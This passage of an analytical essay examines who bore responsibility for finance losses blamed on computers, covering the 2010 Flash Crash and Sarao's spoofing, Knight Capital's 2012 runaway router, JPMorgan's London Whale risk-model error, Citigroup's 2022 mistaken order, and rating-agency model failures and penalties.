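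Press reports had interpreted the September report as clearing the high-frequency trading industry. In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an analyst said that high-frequency traders "were not responsible". The trading records support a narrower claim, that these traders did not start the fall, but they also sold as prices fell. Such selling does little harm on a normal day, but it can do a lot when there are buyers for barely 1,000 contracts, and no rule required anyone to keep buying E-minis.

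The study is also not independent of the official account. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staffs drew on an early version of the paper for their report.

### When the markets came apart

Arbitrageurs traded E-minis against SPY, a fund that holds S&P 500 stocks and itself trades like a stock, and this normally kept the two prices in line. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers "suggestive evidence" that this arbitrage broke down on 6 May and that the breakdown made the crash worse. Without arbitrageurs, Waddell & Reed could sell only to people who wanted E-minis in Chicago.

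In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares the break to the early tremor that precedes the damaging one in an earthquake. But according to Aldrich and colleagues, the two economists dated the break to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and E-minis had already fallen about 3% by then. A broken link could explain the final plunge of 1.7% in 15 seconds, but not how the fall began.

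It is also unclear why the arbitrage stopped. In 1987 arbitrageurs had given up partly because New York's order system was too far behind, but in 2010 the connection worked. Aldrich and colleagues checked how orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, in New Jersey, responded to E-mini price changes in Chicago. They found the usual response, within 7 or 8 thousandths of a second, until the pause. After the pause, the normal response disappeared until about 2:55. They suspect that many arbitrageurs, after buying E-minis and selling SPY throughout the decline, had reached the position limits set by the firms guaranteeing their trades.

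### Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, the owner and only employee of a small London trading company, with contributing to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

In 2009 Sarao had asked a software company to adapt his trading program, including by adding a "cancel if close" function. According to the CFTC's complaint, the resulting program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price, where other traders could see them, and moved them away whenever the price came near. Many traders and programs compare the visible sell orders with the buy orders, and a large number of sell orders suggests that prices are about to drop.

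On 6 May, Sarao ran the program continuously from 12:17 until 2:40. By the end it was displaying orders for 3,600 contracts, nearly as many as all the visible buy orders combined. For over two hours, his orders made up 20–29% of the sell side. He also placed 135 other large sell orders by hand and cancelled all but three. Prosecutors calculated that he made $879,018 that day, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015).

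Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* reports that Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor, supported the CFTC's case with a statement that the program had contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. In a 2016 settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to an "extreme" imbalance (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016), which is not the same as admitting that he caused the crash.

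According to the complaint, Sarao used the program on at least 442 days, only one of which had a flash crash. Critics of the charge pointed to this frequency, and the commentary in *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* inferred that his conduct on 6 May was habitual and therefore did not cause the crash. But a habitual act can cause harm when conditions change, just as someone who strikes matches in a kitchen every day can cause an explosion on the one day that gas is leaking. The 442 days are much better evidence that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash.

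The timing is a bigger problem for the CFTC. Its lawyers wrote that prices typically rebounded once Sarao switched the program off. On 6 May he cancelled the orders at 2:40:12, and within two minutes prices were plunging. He kept placing fake orders by hand until 2:45, but his main program was not running during the steepest part of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such orders by comparing the balance of E-mini orders with the change in price over the next five seconds, using data from 34 days in 2010 and 2011. Adding 2,400 sell orders at Sarao's usual distance from the market price was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 hundredths of a percent. That is about seven cents on a contract worth $55,000, compared with a fall of about $2,750 before the pause. They also found tiny effects in a second calculation that followed prices for two minutes.

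These are averages, mostly from ordinary days, and Sarao's orders were on display for more than two hours. If some traders' programs withdrew once the imbalance passed a certain level, the averages would not show it. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven", but still thought that his orders were probably not necessary for the crash and that the September explanation was sufficient without them.

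The answer affects what regulators should do. Regulators who believe a spoofer caused the crash may expect prosecutions to prevent another one. But if the cause was a large sale in a market short of buyers, another crash can happen even when everyone obeys the law.

### What the records can settle

Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account had made each trade, but not the orders that never led to a trade, so Sarao's fake orders were largely invisible to them. Aldrich and colleagues could see the displayed orders but not who had placed them. Neither group had the rules that the trading programs were following. The records can therefore establish that buyers left and when, but not whether a given program stopped buying because of the falling price, the pile of sell orders or a loss limit set by its owner.

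They also can't show what would have happened without Waddell & Reed or Sarao. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but there was no crash. So stress and heavy message traffic were probably not enough to cause the crash on their own, though one comparison day is weak evidence.

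They also simulated a simple market with one ordinary trader and two high-frequency traders that sell whenever the price drops quickly. They ran the simulation 100 times at each setting and counted a 5% move within about a minute as a crash.

| Chance that the ordinary trader acts at each step | Runs that crashed | Runs that crashed with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
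| 10% | 80 | 92 |

In Aldrich and colleagues' model, a large seller makes crashes more likely, but the absence of ordinary traders has a larger effect. This result depends heavily on the rule they gave the high-frequency traders, which almost guarantees a crash once nobody else is trading. It shows only that their explanation of the Flash Crash is possible.

The cause of the rebound is also disputed. Most accounts credit the five-second trading pause, which people at the exchange had set up as a precaution. But in Aldrich and colleagues' reconstruction, prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed.

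They also noticed that firms trading SPY privately, away from the exchanges, had been reporting their trades later and later since 2:42. The rules let firms report a trade up to 90 seconds afterwards without labelling it late, so old, higher prices appeared among the current ones. On 6 May, the reported prices of SPY differed by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times. On the other 33 days in the sample, this happened at most once a day. Prices turned upwards only when the late reports briefly stopped.

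The confused prices may have led some programs to stop trading until prices made sense again, but they could just as well have been a side effect of the rush of trading. Aldrich and colleagues called their interpretation "preliminary and tenuous".

### The person who set the 9%

Waddell & Reed, the seller, chose its 9% setting deliberately, not through a typing error. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling E-minis when they were far cheaper than SPY, and Yueshen wrote that it "became a victim of the crash". A loss that size is good evidence that nobody at the firm expected what happened, but it doesn't show that the crash was unforeseeable.

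The firm's staff could have foreseen fairly little of what happened. Anyone who sells $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit should know that some may sell at very low prices, since a limit exists to prevent that. The firm had the authority and plenty of time to set one. It is much harder to argue that its staff should have foreseen Accenture shares trading at one cent, which also required stub quotes, stop-loss orders and the disappearance of buyers in another market.

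The evidence that Waddell & Reed's sale caused the crash is stronger than the evidence that Sarao did. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more E-minis than long-term buyers bought. By 2:45, Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000. The two periods may not match exactly, but the firm's sales were roughly as large as the whole gap.

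A price limit that stopped the program after a 2% drop would have taken effect early in the plunge. It would also have left the funds partly unprotected in a falling market, the situation the hedge was meant to avoid.

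## Could people have stopped the losses in time? Knight Capital, JPMorgan and Citigroup

Three large losses happened inside single firms: Knight Capital, an American broker, in August 2012; JPMorgan in the first half of 2012; and Citigroup in May 2022. In the Flash Crash, nobody could have stopped the selling at its source, because it came from thousands of accounts at many firms. Here, each firm had the authority to stop its own trading, so whether its staff had an excuse depends mostly on what they knew and how much time they had. Regulators could also demand the firms' messages and computer logs, which show who saw what and when.

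### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble came from Power Peg, an old function of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

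Power Peg also split up orders. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep trading for as long as it ran, even once an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

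Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. On the seven updated servers, the router would stop after ten purchases. On the eighth, the same flag would start Power Peg, which would keep buying 100 shares at a time indefinitely. On 1 August the defective code processed 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Customers' orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to email a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To recognize the problem, a reader would also have needed to know that Power Peg should no longer have been on the servers, and the word "disabled" may have sounded reassuring.

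At 9:30 the market opened and the unwanted trading began. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or sound an alarm. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

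Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team tried undoing the most recent change, a natural first step, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left Power Peg as the only code that the flag could activate, so more customer orders set it off.

By the time Knight stopped the router, about 45 minutes after the market opened, it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

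Knight's last good chance to act came in the first few minutes after 9:30. The fault was hard to find, but staff could have disconnected the router without finding it. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Knight had the authority to disconnect the router but had not told its technology staff when to do so. Tyler Capital's staff did have a practice of stopping when in doubt, and they still took almost 30 minutes to use their kill switch in 2017, so it would be harsh to expect Knight's staff to have acted within one or two minutes.

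The people who designed Knight's controls had far more time. The SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no limit on its total exposure that would automatically stop trading. It paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets.

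For most of those 45 minutes, Knight's staff could have disconnected the program. WatersTechnology's headline about the episode, *Risk Management a Challenge When Algos Go Rogue*, suggests instead that the program had escaped human control.

### JPMorgan's new measure of risk

At JPMorgan, people chose the trades that lost the money. A small group in London worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. They traded credit derivatives, which pay out when companies default. One of them, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale.

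At the start of 2012 the bank wanted the group to reduce its risk. Selling would have been expensive, so the traders added new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. The net amount of debt their contracts covered grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The office's value at risk exceeds its limit and pushes the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million |
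| 23 January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approves a temporary increase in the bank's limit |
| End of January | The bank adopts a new model, and the office's value at risk falls from $132 million to $66 million |
| Early March | A different risk measure shows that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year |
| 23 March | Ina Drew, who runs the office, orders the traders to stop trading |
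| 13 April | Dimon calls press reports about the trades a "tempest in a teapot" |
| 10 May | The bank discloses losses of about $2 billion and returns to its old model |

The new model halved the reported risk without anyone selling anything. JPMorgan's internal task force, which reported in January 2013, found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy figures between them by hand. It also found that one formula, which measured how much a rate had changed, divided the difference between the new and old rates by their sum instead of their average.

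Suppose the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%:

correct change = (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 ≈ 9.5%

spreadsheet's change = (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement.

Suppose a portfolio loses $10 million for each 1% rise in the rate, and that the rate's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. On 5% of days the rate rises by more than 1.645 standard deviations, so the one-day value at risk at the 95% level is 1.645 × 5 × $10 million, or about $82 million. The mistake halves the measured standard deviation to 2.5%, which halves value at risk to about $41 million. Managers would expect to lose more than $41 million on one day in twenty, but would lose that much on about one day in five.

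The task force thought the mistake had probably lowered the figure, but it may not account for the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways. After going back to the old model, the bank restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Value at risk was only one of the office's limits. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its limits between January and the end of April. The portfolio exceeded one limit, on how much it could lose if the cost of insuring debt rose slightly, by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Staff tended to respond that the measure was out of date or badly designed. When the estimate of a possible $6.3 billion loss arrived in March, one of the office's senior risk managers dismissed it as "garbage", but the eventual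 loss was about $6.2 billion.

The estimate described a bad year, and measures of this kind can be wrong, so it should not be treated as an accurate forecast. But the risk manager rejected it because it was two or three times higher than before, even though the portfolio had roughly tripled in size.

The best chance to act was in late January. The office had exceeded its limit under a model the bank had trusted until then, and Dimon and Drew had the authority to make it shrink the portfolio. They had weeks to decide. The traders' supervisors also knew that Iksil was worried about the size of the positions. Instead of shrinking the portfolio, the bank raised the limit and then switched to a new model, which the office had pressed the reviewers to approve quickly.

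In March, Drew ordered trading to stop, but it was too late to prevent most of the loss. By then the portfolio was so large that the bank couldn't sell much without moving prices against itself, and other traders knew it would have to sell. The portfolio lost about $1.4 billion in the first quarter and another $4.4 billion in the second.

Senior managers also received figures that were too optimistic. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, the Senate report found that managers had pressured traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months. However, hundreds of breaches of the limits appeared in reports that JPMorgan sent to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulated it. The regulator's officials said they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measurements should have been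 a "red flag".

Press accounts of the task force's report again differed on whether to emphasize the model or the people. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* emphasized the model, while a New York Times summary, reposted by the research site beSpacific, described "a breakdown at the highest levels of management". Six months earlier, JPMorgan Chase's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept pace.

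American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013 for weak risk controls, unreliable valuation of the trades and failure to pass on what senior managers knew. The CFTC fined the bank another $100 million the next month for the way the traders had sold such large amounts.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the exposure to share prices that the bank was taking on from a client. The tool that could have helped list the shares wasn't working, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator that fined the bank. The system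 created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the price of the index, about $7,684. But the system wasn't receiving the price and used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

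At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest concerned soft blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings. One soft limit applied to the value of the whole order, but its message was only that the system could not find the value because it lacked market data. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading them all.

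The hard blocks removed some of the order, and other controls stopped more of it later.

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the trader's entry | 349 | $444 billion |
| Removed by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected before reaching the execution algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

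After the hard blocks, the system displayed a final confirmation prompt, this time with the order's remaining value, about $196 billion. The trader had the authority to cancel and could have taken as long as necessary, but clicked "OK" and missed the last chance to keep the error from reaching the market.

The bank then sent $189 billion of orders to an execution algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the trader's mistake. As European shares fell, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why, but it didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own order, even though its system was suspending many of the bank's trades.

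At 9:07 the trader checked a different system, which showed the bank's exposure to the market, and saw that the bank had sold far too much. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 9:10:30. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out almost all the alerts, emailed the desk about the problem at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup had by then sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The damage could have been much worse, since Citigroup had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. The execution algorithm limited the loss by selling slowly, and the trader discovered the error before anyone responsible for monitoring did.

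The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million for failings in its controls, most importantly the lack of a hard block on the value of a whole order. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, roughly 12,000 times the average sale in the trader's intended order. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% early in the Covid pandemic and never reviewed it.

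The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Citigroup a further £33.9 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Both regulators held the bank responsible, but The TRADE ran the headline *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The trader had a clear chance to cancel, so doesn't quite fit what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the bank had left one person to catch an error that its systems could have blocked.

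### Speed, attention and incentives

In *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System*, Lo (2017) quotes a modern version of Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong "will go wrong faster and bigger when computers are involved". This describes Knight well. No group of people could have placed 4 million mistaken trades by hand in 45 minutes, and the firm was losing about $10 million a minute while its staff tried to understand why. When losses grow that fast, people have to make the useful decisions beforehand, such as where to set an automatic limit.

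Attention mattered more than speed in the Citigroup case, because the trader could have spent an hour on the final confirmation. Reading 711 warnings at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes, and traders who often see warnings learn that most of them don't matter. Suppose a trader sees ten such boxes a day and makes a serious mistake once every four years. Only one box in 10,000 then concerns a serious mistake, so dismissing a box unread is nearly always harmless. A bank that relies on traders to read the boxes should expect them to miss the serious one.

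Neither explanation fits JPMorgan, whose managers had weeks to act and were arguing about the figures that should have worried them. Incentives are a better explanation. A lower value at risk let the traders keep and enlarge their positions, so they had much more reason to look for mistakes in a measure that gave a high number than in the new model, which gave a lower one. Even if nobody cheats, when people investigate only the results they dislike, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that make the risk look smaller.

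This difference also affects which safeguards would help. Lo thinks financial technology should become robust enough to be foolproof, and a hard block on the whole order would have stopped Citigroup's mistake no matter what the trader clicked. But a block at JPMorgan would have worked only if the people it restrained could not change it. They raised one limit and replaced the model behind it. Citigroup had a similar weakness. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how traders in another part of the bank made about 985 changes, 31 of them increases, to a limit on the size of the prices they quoted electronically, without the required approval.

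### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

People who know the outcome can pick out the warnings that mattered and forget the many that didn't. This is a serious objection to treating the emails at Knight as a missed warning. They were obscure, staff had no instructions to read them, and the SEC called them only a "potential opportunity" to find the fault. The objection also applies to some extent to Citigroup. In November 2020 the bank's internal auditors rated many of the controls on its electronic trading as ineffective, but they judged that the automatic checks on orders and the monitoring of alerts were working. Managers who read that report therefore had some reason to deal with other problems first.

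A fairer test is whether the firm had set limits in advance that should have alerted it. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, and the unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times that. JPMorgan had also set its own limits, and Citigroup had set a soft limit of $100 million on a whole order. People could see that these limits had failed to restrain anyone without knowing how the day would end. The test isn't perfect, because firms set some limits low enough that breaches are routine. JPMorgan's hundreds of breaches may have made each new one seem less important, although a manager could also have taken them as a reason to reduce the positions or set better limits.

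Earlier mistakes are also good evidence, because people learned of them before the large loss. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Other groups at the firm also already had some of the safeguards that SMARS lacked. There were written procedures for installing code, and some of one group's trading strategies shut down automatically if they lost too much.

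Citigroup had more warnings. According to the PRA, the bank's auditors found in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft limits, including in the system that the trader used in 2022. The auditors wrote that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market. That month the PRA also wrote to banks about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Three months later, a trader on the same kind of desk closed a warning that appeared so often that traders were used to it, and sent an order with the wrong price limits. In May 2021 a software fault switched off a check for duplicate orders, and Citigroup's systems generated over a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped them.

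Citigroup was working on these problems, and by the end of May 2022 it had fixed a significant majority of the issues in its internal reports. A review of its trading controls had produced a list of 59 actions, which could explain why one missing block was not added sooner. But its New York desk had used a hard block on the value of whole orders since 2013. The London desk got one on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the mistake.

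## Who was punished and who was not

Even when people initially blamed computers, regulators could penalize only firms or individuals. The record of penalties is therefore a rough check on whether blaming technology helped anyone escape punishment.

| Episode | Main culprit according to official investigators | Firms that paid | Individuals penalized | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | Heavy selling by portfolio insurers and a few other institutions | None | None | None |
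| Mortgage and CDO ratings, 2004–07 | Regulators, executives and rating agencies | S&P, $1.375 billion; Moody's, nearly $864 million | None in either settlement | Both acknowledged facts |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | One fund company's automated sale | None for the sale | Sarao: $38.6 million, four months in jail and a year of home detention | Guilty plea |
| Knight, 2012 | Missing controls | $12 million | None | Neither admitted nor denied the findings |
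| JPMorgan, 2012 | Managers and weak risk controls | About $1 billion | British regulators fined one executive; American prosecutors charged two traders, then dropped the case | Admitted breaking securities law |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Missing controls | £27.8 million and £33.9 million | None | Settled both cases |

The size of the fines had little to do with the damage. Citigroup's fines exceeded its trading loss, while Knight's came to less than 3% of what it lost. Nobody paid a penalty for portfolio insurance, because selling shares by a formula was legal. Waddell & Reed's decision to sell $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit was also legal. Regulators punish people for breaking rules, and someone can help cause a crash without breaking any. This explains most of the outcomes in the table better than a habit of blaming machines does.

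### What the rating agencies admitted

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*). The Washington Times (2015) put the cost at more than a year of S&P's profits. The settlement was less than half of one percent of the $290 billion that the IMF estimated investors had lost on ABS CDOs.

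S&P's admissions, in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, mostly concern how managers treated the models. In 2004 the head of the CDO group set commercial goals for an update to CDO Evaluator: it should raise the ratings of investment-grade deals by two or three notches, or steps on the rating scale, to win more business in synthetic CDOs. He also resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought S&P would lose customers. S&P slowed the release after an investment bank warned in July 2005 that the new version would end S&P's advantage over Moody's and Fitch on some lower-rated pools.

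In November 2006 the head of the S&P group that monitored mortgage bonds sent executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, badly overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the protection for the lowest-rated tranche. The following February her staff recommended public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals, but a committee that included people who rated new deals issued warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals. For the next five months S&P kept rating CDOs of subprime bonds without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected. On 10 July 2007 it put 612 classes of subprime bonds on watch for downgrades.

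None of this was a mathematical mistake, and a better formula would not have helped if the same managers had decided when to start using it.

Accounts differ on whether S&P admitted wrongdoing. A senior Department of Justice official said it had admitted facts that made clear "its own unlawful role" in the crisis. S&P's spokeswoman told reporters that it had settled to avoid the delay and expense of litigation, and The Washington Times reported that it did not admit wrongdoing. Both sides could presumably sign because a company can admit what its managers did and still deny that it was illegal.

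Moody's settled in January 2017. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*, the company acknowledged that since 2001 it had rated mortgage bonds below Aaa (its name for AAA) with an internal tool that did not calculate expected losses. Moody's had told the public that its ratings mainly measured expected loss. The tool was designed to "replicate" ratings from an earlier model, so it could not independently detect that mortgages had become riskier. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check had found the ratings "4 notches off".

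Moody's also admitted that from 2004 it had rated some Aaa CDO securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published. Many of the banks arranging the deals knew this, but Moody's did not tell the market generally. In a later case, the SEC (2018) announced that Moody's would pay $15 million for failures of internal control over its mortgage models.

### Why so few senior bankers stood trial

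Neither settlement penalized an individual. The managers in S&P's statement of facts appear only by job title, although several of them made identifiable decisions.

When the Department of Justice announced the S&P settlement, it reported nearly 10,000 financial fraud cases over three years against nearly 15,000 defendants, including more than 2,900 accused of mortgage fraud. But no chief executive of a large Wall Street bank went to prison over the crisis. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns managers whose hedge funds had collapsed. Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse did go to prison, but for hiding losses on mortgage bonds after the market had started to fall. The banks paid far more than the rating agencies. According to the Washington Times, Bank of America paid $17 billion and Citigroup paid $7 billion in 2014.

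One explanation is that most of the conduct was not provably criminal. To prove fraud, prosecutors generally have to show intent to deceive. An executive who believed a AAA rating may have been negligent, but he was not lying when he called the bond safe. Models may have protected people most by providing evidence that they had acted in good faith, which meant that nobody had to claim a computer was to blame.

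Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, was unconvinced. He noted in a 2014 essay in the *New York Review of Books* that a jury may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. He suspected that prosecutors had other priorities, that the government's own part in the housing boom made them hesitate, and that they had grown used to settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals. Attorney General Eric Holder had given senators another reason in 2013, saying that some banks were so large that prosecuting them could hurt the economy. He later said people had misunderstood him. His argument applies only to prosecuting banks, not their managers, since a bank can survive the conviction of one manager.

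The difficulty of proving intent probably accounts for much of the leniency towards chief executives, who were often several steps removed from the models. This explanation is less convincing for the managers who slowed the updates and held back the downgrades, because their emails recorded their reasons. Even so, prosecutors would have had to prove that the managers meant to deceive investors and were not just protecting market share while hoping for the best.

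### The coding error that Moody's hid

Two clearer cases involved a different credit product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006. A CPDO was a note that earned money by insuring companies' debts through credit default swaps. For each dollar from an investor, it could insure up to $15 of debt. At that limit, if the insurance contracts lost 4% of the amount they covered, the investor lost 60%. After a loss, the note's formula called for more risk, up to the same limit, to win the money back, which ABN Amro itself compared to a gambler doubling his bets.

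Moody's rated the first CPDO Aaa in September 2006. According to the SEC (2010), an analyst in New York found a coding error in Moody's model the following January while investigating why its results differed from those of an investment bank's model. The error had raised the model's results for eleven issuers' notes, worth just under $1 billion, by 1.5 to 3.5 notches.

In this case, Moody's could have truthfully blamed a software error, but it did not. A member of the rating committee wrote that he was inclined to accept more generous assumptions rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code in February 2007. In April the committee voted not to change the ratings, partly to protect the company's reputation and partly to avoid confirming a competitor's criticism. When Moody's began downgrading the notes in January 2008, it cited market conditions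 and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May.

This is the reverse of scapegoating. A firm that sells a model's output has a strong reason not to blame the model, even when the model is at fault. Blaming the bug would have given Moody's an excuse for the original ratings, but it would also have cast doubt on its other ratings.

Moody's dismissed three managers. The SEC brought no fraud case because its jurisdiction was uncertain, as the committee had met in France and Britain and the notes were sold in Europe. Congress has since extended American courts' jurisdiction over such cases.

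### The Australian court and the AAA rating

S&P rated CPDOs too. Thirteen Australian local councils sued after buying about A$16 million of them and getting back less than 10% of their money. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia examined each assumption in S&P's modelling.

To get a AAA rating, the note had to fail in fewer than 728 of 100,000 simulations (0.728%). The result depended heavily on a few inputs, including the cost of insuring the companies' debts and how much that cost varied.

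| Input | What S&P assumed | A change that would have cost the note its AAA rating |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the cost of insurance | 15% | 25% (the actual average was about 28%) |
| Cost of insurance at the start | 0.36% a year | 0.294%, the actual figure on the day S&P rated the councils' notes |
| How long the cost would stay low | One year | Two years |

The 15% figure came from ABN Amro, which told S&P in writing five times that it was the historical average. S&P could easily have calculated the average itself but did not. Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year of low costs over two, except that only one year produced a AAA rating.

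By the time S&P rated the notes that the councils bought, its staff had realised that 15% was too low. They rated the notes AAA without running the model, on the grounds that the deal was a copy of an earlier one. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model".

S&P could not defend itself by citing the simulation results. Jagot held that investors could take a AAA rating to mean that S&P thought the notes extremely safe and had reached this opinion with reasonable care. That required someone at S&P to have good reasons for the inputs, and she found that nobody had them. She found S&P negligent and its rating misleading. She also found against ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), the firm that had sold the councils the notes, and rejected the argument that the councils had been careless. On appeal in 2014, the judges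 said that council officers "could never have asked the right questions", according to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes Jagot's judgment as probably the first anywhere against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. The appeal court largely upheld the judgment.

Jagot had made each of the three companies liable for a third of the councils' losses, but InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014) reported that the appeal judges held them 100% liable. This is one practical answer to the problem of many hands, because if each company can owe the whole amount, none of them gains much by blaming the others.

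The ruling would have helped few of the investors who lost most in the crisis. The law firm CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* noted that a claim would be much harder for sophisticated buyers who could assess the risk or pay someone to do it. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had assembled the CDOs they lost money on, so they could hardly have argued that they were in the same position as a rural council.

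### Sarao and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors first charged Navinder Sarao with 22 counts, which carried a maximum of 380 years in prison. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Fortune (2016) reported that the sentencing guidelines range was 78 to 97 months in prison. In a separate civil case, the CFTC obtained an order requiring him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in profits.

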